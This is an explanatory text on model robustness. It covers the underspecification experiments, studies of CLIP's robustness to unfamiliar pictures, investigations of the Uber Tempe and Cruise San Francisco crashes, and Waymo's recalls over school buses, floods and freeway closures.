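In the cow example, the background rule scored higher than the shape rule, so choosing by test score would select the wrong one. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the good and bad rules score the same. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently in use, and their test scores give no reason to prefer one of them.

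Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its internal numbers. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network that other researchers had trained on about 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times with different random choices. They then tested all the copies on ObjectNet and on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage.

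| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The standard deviation, in percentage points, measures how much the copies' scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet copies would be about half a point apart on ordinary photographs but roughly ten points apart on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on damaged ones. Copies that scored well on one kind of damage did not reliably score well on another, so a developer would need a separate stress test for each kind.

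A simple model of an epidemic, also from the paper, shows why a better measurement of the same kind would not break the tie. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.1 per day. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 fits exactly, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. But under the first pair of values about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and under the second about 30%. More precise counts from the first weeks cannot separate them, because both pairs predict the same counts. A forecaster needs another kind of information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

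A larger test set of ordinary photographs would only confirm that the 50 networks are equally accurate on such photographs. Averaging the networks may not help either, because the average includes the bad ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They trained ten copies of a network that detects eye damage from diabetes, using different random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test of 3,712 images. Scores vary more on smaller tests anyway, but the researchers calculated that test size alone would produce such a large difference less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies had almost equally good calibration (the match between estimated risk and actual rates of disease) on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed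 markedly on the fifth.

Researchers also tested 15 networks that predict kidney injury from the hospital records of 703,782 patients. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra samples at other times from patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test partly reflects what staff already suspect, as in the sepsis records. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more between networks. One network changed its predictions much more than another that differed only in its seed. A network trained without any time information scored just as well on the standard test.

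But random seeds explain little of the loss on ObjectNet. The ResNet copies all scored close to 26%, so the main cause must be something they shared, such as their training photographs or design. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed probably understates the problem, since developers make many other arbitrary choices.

Researchers who compare methods can also mistake a lucky seed for an improvement. One recent analysis estimated that 86% of papers on medical image classification had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that a new method beat an old one. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that this estimate left out the variation between seeds. When that variation is included, a paper needs more evidence to support such a claim.

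### CLIP and the case for broader data

Most of the networks in these studies were trained on ImageNet, so the failures might be due more to ImageNet than to neural networks in general. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, provided a way to check. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. CLIP has one network that converts images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the caption whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Researchers can therefore test CLIP on ImageNet without training it on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

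OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compares CLIP models with networks trained on ImageNet, using seven collections of unfamiliar pictures that include ObjectNet, drawings and the rebuilt test set. ResNet-101, a typical ImageNet network, made five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet. CLIP models reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the other collections by up to 75%. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes the largest CLIP model as the first of its kind to be about as robust as humans across many such changes in the test pictures.

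Researchers measure this advantage as effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy expected from an ImageNet network with the same ImageNet score

The formula from Recht and colleagues predicts that an ImageNet network scoring 75% on the original test will score about 63% on the rebuilt one. CLIP models typically lose about 6 points instead of 12, so one that starts at 75% would score about 69%. Its effective robustness would be 6 points, the difference between its score and the predicted 63%. The flaw that Engstrom and colleagues found does not undermine this comparison, because both kinds of model are tested on the same harder photographs.

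The advantage mostly disappeared when OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet by training a simple classifier on its image features. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet but rose noticeably on the rebuilt test set, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. A developer who checked the adapted model only on the rebuilt set would have missed the loss elsewhere.

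### What made CLIP more robust

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five differences between CLIP and earlier networks as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text in classification, and a training method that pulls the representations of matching images and text together.

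Earlier work had already ruled out the number of training images as the source of effective robustness. Training a network on a random subset of the same collection lowers its accuracy but does not change its effective robustness.

To test the role of text in training, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The model trained with text was no more robust. They also trained a network without CLIP's method on about 15 million Flickr images, a collection on which CLIP-style training does improve robustness. This network learned first from the images alone, then from class names found by a simple word search in the captions, and did nearly as well as CLIP. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, compared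 with CLIP's 37.9%, and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar collections, compared with 19.9%. Changing the captions used in classification and applying CLIP's type of training method to ImageNet photographs also made no real difference to robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from more diverse training images. Text helped indirectly, because captions let developers use web images that nobody had labelled by hand.

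Their experiments are good evidence that the images matter more than the text, but they used models that got fewer than 40% of ImageNet photographs right, about half the accuracy of OpenAI's best version of CLIP. They also compared whole collections without varying diversity alone, so another difference between the collections could explain the results. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* takes the opposite view about text, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

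### Does broad data remove the assumption?

A model trained on much of the web may do well on drawings because it has learned to handle unfamiliar styles, or because it has already seen many drawings. In the second case, the test no longer measures how the model performs outside its training data.

OpenAI looked for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. Across 35 test collections, the typical overlap was about 2%, and it raised the overall score on any collection by at most 0.6 points. ObjectNet had no overlap because its pictures were newer than the training data. Copies therefore cannot explain CLIP's results, but the training data could still contain drawings very similar to the test images.

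*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) examined this question using LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the test sketches that had a near-copy in LAION, but only 35% of those least like anything in it. The researchers then removed every image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training photograph did, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and trained CLIP again. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet score as CLIP, would get about 14%. The removed images therefore accounted for only about 15% of CLIP's advantage over such a network.

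This is strong evidence that broad data does more than supply close matches to the test pictures. But the retrained model had seen many sketches. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, the researchers removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and other things. The model may have combined what it learned from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs, which is useful but different from handling a style it had never seen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues explain that removing every sketch would require a nearly perfect sketch detector and a decision about borderline cases, such as tattoos.

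The handwritten digits in the MNIST collection came closer to an unfamiliar test, because CLIP's training data contained almost nothing like them. CLIP got 88% of the digits right, fewer than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, OpenAI's paper on CLIP, concludes that the model does little about brittleness itself and relies on training data so varied that every new picture will resemble something in it, which the paper calls "a naive assumption that, as MNIST demonstrates, is easy to violate". CLIP could do little better than guess on tasks unlikely to appear in its training data, such as judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph.

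Training on broad data removes some assumptions, such as that people will photograph a chair from the front. Designers still assume that the pictures a classifier is used on will resemble something on the web, which is harder to check. A tester could look through ImageNet's classes and notice that drawings were missing, but nobody can look through 400 million images. Specialised pictures, such as hospital scans, may be rare in web data, and collecting more of them would not remove the shortcuts that classifiers can learn from them.

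Underspecification also persists when models are trained on broader data. Training on 300 million images made BiT much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but copies of BiT still differed from one another far more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet than on ordinary photographs.

Experiments like the one with sketches are difficult for outside researchers to repeat on the leading models of 2026, because they require the training data, which companies rarely release. OpenAI did not publish CLIP's, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used LAION. Testing on new photographs avoids part of this problem, but only until a later model trains on them. ObjectNet's pictures are now publicly available, but its licence requires anyone who posts one online to keep a one-pixel red border around it, so developers can check for the border and exclude those pictures from the training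 data.

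## Two driverless-car accidents: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

A driverless car has to classify everything around it many times a second and, unlike an image classifier, act on the results, so one part's mistakes become another part's inputs. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. In both cases the sensors had detected the pedestrian several seconds before the impact, and the failures came from how the software used that information.

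### How a driverless car works

Both cars drove by continuously repeating four steps. First, they detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Next, software classified each object, for example as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, and tracked it. The software then predicted where each object would go in the next few seconds. Finally, it planned a path and speed that would avoid those predicted positions, and sent commands to the steering and brakes. Prediction matters because a car at 45 mph covers 66 feet every second, so the plan has to account for where a pedestrian will be by the time the car arrives.

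### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software was following a test route at about 45 mph. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over if needed. Herzberg, aged 49, was crossing the road from the median, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were working.

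| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
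| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds that gap had closed and the software detected an emergency, but it was designed to hold back the brakes for one second. At 0.2 seconds it sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

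### Why the software did not predict her path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for objects of its class. The software normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along it. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the old tracking history and treated the object as new, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

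A short history of Herzberg's positions would have been enough to predict that she would be in the car's lane when it arrived. According to the NTSB's measurements, she was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds, she was just entering the left through lane, about 20 feet from the median. She had covered 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. At that pace, she would be about 43 feet from the median when the car arrived, and the car's lane ran from roughly 33 to 47 feet. The car was still 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 70 feet of hard braking.

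The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but the unstable labels and the discarded history probably mattered more. The NTSB says the missing goal is why the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. That explanation is doubtful because, according to the rest of the report, the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians continuously and measured their speed. The NTSB doesn't explain why the labels kept changing, although a person pushing a bicycle is presumably harder to classify than a person or a bicycle alone.

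### Why the car did not brake

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber's engineers limited automatic braking because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car could slow by at most 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), and its braking could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software waited one second to let it check the hazard or the operator take over. It did not warn the operator when the wait began. If the collision was still avoidable after that second, the car braked up to its limits. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

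The one-second wait probably did less harm than the failed prediction. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the wait began. Ignoring any delay in the brakes, immediate braking within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 32 and 35 mph.

The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, got similar results on a test track, where a standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle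 or slowed considerably before hitting it.

| Design choice | Assumption behind it | Effect in Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the tracking history when the label changes | Labels stay the same long enough to reveal how an object moves | The software repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was crossing |
| Predict from a typical goal | Vehicles and bicycles follow lanes, and people cross at crosswalks | It predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane |
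| Wait one second before emergency braking | The alarm may be false, and if it is real the operator will act | The car lost most of the 1.2 seconds it had left |
| Never brake hard if a crash is unavoidable | The operator will already have taken over | The car planned only a gentle slowdown |
| Switch off Volvo's braking system | Uber's software and the operator can replace it | Nothing else applied the brakes |

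Uber could defend most of these choices for an experimental car as long as the operator was watching the road.

### The safety operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start braking or steering in time to prevent the crash. It therefore named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The evidence for this is strong, since an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg despite the software's faults.

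The NTSB also held Uber responsible for relying so heavily on the operator. Research on pilots, air traffic controllers and others shows that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one, partly to run more cars. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in less than a year. It had no safety division and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB listed these failings as contributing causes, all resulting from an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine.

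Uber had anticipated that people would cross in the middle of a block. It trained its operators to expect this, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. In a one-day count on the 500-foot stretch of road around the crash site, the city recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, although a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers. Uber still left mid-block crossing out of the goals its software could assign and relied on the operator to deal with it. The NTSB does not say whether anyone at Uber had considered what would happen if an object's label kept changing.

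Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's records for the 18 months before the crash list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. In two others, Uber's car hit an object, a bent post in one case and a parked car in the other. This record gave little warning of a problem with pedestrians, perhaps because operators who braked for people in the road prevented the collisions that would have revealed it.

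### Uber's repairs

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It had also removed the one-second wait, let the car brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable, and let the braking build up four times as fast. By the same rough calculation as before, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to just over 20 mph even if the new software had recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds ahead. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put two people back in each car, and installed a system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds.

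In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the car would have hit her, and braked in time. This is evidence that the repair worked for that accident, but not strong evidence that it would work in other situations. Uber's road tests were also undemanding. In late 2019 they were still limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles. It had never run a service with nobody at the wheel.

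### The collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was already charging passengers for driverless rides when its accident happened. It hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise published Exponent's analysis, with many passages blacked out, alongside a law firm's report on Cruise's dealings with regulators (Cruise, 2024).

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had.

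Cruise's software had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. Nearly five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it used these predictions only to check whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not to predict what would happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked and steered for an unidentified obstacle only a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped.

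Opinions differ on whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was the moment she landed in its lane. The software reacted about half a second after that. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop.

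Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car should have reacted earlier. Koopman notes that it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It then had several warnings, including the woman getting stuck in the next lane and the Nissan hitting her. Exponent's figures support Koopman's argument, since a computer that started braking when the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds to spare, even if few human drivers could have reacted so quickly.

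### Pulling over with a person underneath

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It then began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to make collisions less dangerous. A car that stays in a traffic lane after a minor bump may cause a second crash or block an ambulance, so engineers try to bring it to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping out of the way. Koopman notes that, despite the name, this condition guarantees only a stable stop, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over is safe after most collisions because the person or vehicle that was hit is no longer touching the car, but if someone is underneath, any movement can injure them further.

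The software had a safer response for serious collisions, an emergency stop. It chose between stopping and pulling over by estimating how severe the collision was, based partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was hit. It worked out the side from the object's tracked position just before the impact. But the woman was now so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was visible, sticking out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over.

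Even then the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But Cruise's map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software calculated that the car still had to move. According to Exponent, the root cause was that the software misjudged the side of the impact, and the map error contributed. The software had not kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage, because it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response to a collision.

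The car had other evidence that something was wrong. A camera on its left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement enough to make a front wheel spin. The resulting mismatch between wheel speeds looked like a mechanical fault and triggered a safety mode meant for malfunctions, the only safeguard that worked. It stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. Without it, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet.

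Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that after probably hitting a pedestrian, the car should have needed their approval before driving on. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. This would block traffic for longer after some harmless bumps, but designers wouldn't have to foresee exactly how someone might end up under the car.

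### How much Cruise could have foreseen

According to Koopman, Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". They had a point about the first collision, which was a long-tail event. One car rarely throws a pedestrian in front of another, and this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving.

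The same defence is much weaker for the dragging, since any car that hits a pedestrian may end up on top of them. Cruise had partly prepared for this, because its software would have made an emergency stop if it had recognised a frontal impact. But the design implicitly relied on tracking data from just before an impact to show where the person was, and such data is least reliable at very short range, where the car's own body blocks the sensors' view. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so checking each part for malfunctions would not have revealed the problem. A stress test could have revealed it by placing a dummy low in front of the bumper and checking whether the car stayed still after hitting it. Cruise blacked out much of the material on how it had designed and justified its collision responses, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had considered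 such a case.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxi service

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, said the defect could cause a car to try to pull over after a crash when it should not. Cruise sent a software update to the test cars it was running under human supervision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* confirms that the software had responded to many collisions by pulling over and to others by staying put.

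By then California had suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. It did so on 24 October, partly because, as Cruise later acknowledged, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident. The law firm found that Cruise's leaders already knew about the dragging that morning. They had planned to play a video that showed it rather than mention it themselves, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof that they had meant to mislead anyone, but it was working for Cruise and General Motors and had not interviewed the regulators.

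The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives, laid off 24% of its staff and cancelled its expansion plans, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise had not resumed carrying passengers without a driver by then, so the repaired software never had to handle a collision in regular driverless service.

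## Waymo's robotaxis at school buses, floods and road works, 2025–2026

Unlike Cruise, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its robotaxis on the road after its failures, so there is a record of how its repairs performed. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it filed recalls over school buses, flooded roads, freeway road works and police officers directing traffic. These are ordinary driving hazards, and in several cases the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly.

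A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the regulator, NHTSA. Because Waymo owns its robotaxis, it can recall them by updating their software or limiting where they drive. The recall reports are the most detailed public account of these failures, but Waymo wrote them and explained each cause in only a sentence or two.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

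Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. Waymo designed its cars to do this, and also to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the two behaviours began to conflict after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

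The priority features existed before the fault. They were safe only as long as the prediction software almost never reported that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way. The new release broke that condition, which made the priority features dangerous without any change to the features themselves.

Engineers who test one part at a time can easily miss a fault like this. The new predictions may have been more accurate on average, and moving out of a bus's way is usually right. Testing every combination of features is hard, because 50 features form 1,225 pairs and changing one feature affects 49 of them. But stopped school buses are common enough that a company could reasonably test every release against them. The recall report does not say whether Waymo did, and the fault may have been rare enough for such a test to miss.

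Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that the company later links to the fault |
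| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a car passes a school bus in Atlanta |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an update outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The update made waiting for the bus a higher priority than moving out of another vehicle's way. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

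### After the school bus repair

Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had counted 19 violations by the time NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so some of the 19 violations either led to no citation or had another cause.

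Austin could count violations unusually well because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that five of the violations came after Waymo said in a 5 November letter that the update was in place. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, since it did not reach the last cars until 17 November.

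Later violations are harder to excuse. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars in a district parking lot. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total was 24. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo says it collected data with the district on different light patterns and conditions, and that its performance had improved materially since the update.

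One of the January violations had a cause that the update could not have fixed. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, on a street without a central divider. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

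The car's software had not classified it as blocking the bus, so the fault that prompted the recall may well have been absent. The car waited for human approval, the safeguard Koopman had wanted in the Cruise accident, but the human gave the wrong answer and the car committed the same violation. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair had worked. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six violations. NHTSA has kept its own total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

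The word "most" is hard to interpret without the total number of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the period after the repair. If there were 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten (invented figures), most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3. So the repair may have removed one cause and left others. The violations continued after it, although the Austin district had asked Waymo to guarantee that they would stop.

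Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no school bus citations since March. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this claim. If correct, it is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where cameras can record cars passing school buses. But elsewhere a car may pass a bus unrecorded, and schools were closed for part of that period.

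### Remote help during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, three weeks before the wrong answer in Austin, a power cut in San Francisco exposed another weakness of remote help. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at or near junctions. Waymo suspended its service that evening. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions the videos of stationary cars that people posted online.

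The cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and now needed to adapt them to the size of its fleet.

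A calculation shows how a system that works on other days can fail like this. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request for help per hour of driving, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. Answering them all takes about 8.3 hours of work per hour, so ten workers can keep up. Now suppose dark traffic signals make each car send ten requests per hour of driving, or one every six minutes. Ten workers can still answer only 1,200 requests an hour, or one per car every 50 minutes, so each car drives for six minutes and then stands still for about 44.

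The staffing level in this example assumes that cars need help at different times. That is a reasonable assumption for oddly parked lorries and confusing roadworks, but a power cut affects every car in the area at once. Tests with a few cars would not reveal the problem even if they included unlit traffic lights, because each car would get a prompt answer.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights with less hesitation. Fewer requests for human checks would shorten the queue, but people would check fewer of the cars' decisions. To keep the checks without the queue, Waymo would need many workers who have little to do on normal days, and more of them as the fleet grows.

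### Driving into a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. This happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and drove in anyway.

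NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect in general terms. On faster roads, a car might slow but not stop when it detected floodwater, which could make it lose control. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with either of two generations of Waymo's driving system, and the affected versions dated back to March 2022.

Waymo had foreseen floods, since its software could recognise water that might be impassable. The recall report describes the new restrictions as "additional", which implies that Waymo had already limited driving in some risky conditions before the incident. The fault was in how the car responded once it detected the water. The report does not explain why the car responded differently on faster roads. A designer might worry that sudden braking at 40 mph would cause a rear-end crash, much as Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, but that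 is speculation.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began narrowing its cars' operating domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA accepted this as an interim measure but noted that Waymo still had to supply a final remedy, which the company was developing when it filed the recall on 6 May.

### Closed freeway lanes

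Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California's freeways without offering such rides. In April 2026, its cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, Arizona, and drove past them into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one case on 11 April and five on 19 April.

Contractors had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps before any car arrived. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. But on 18 May seven cars entered lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

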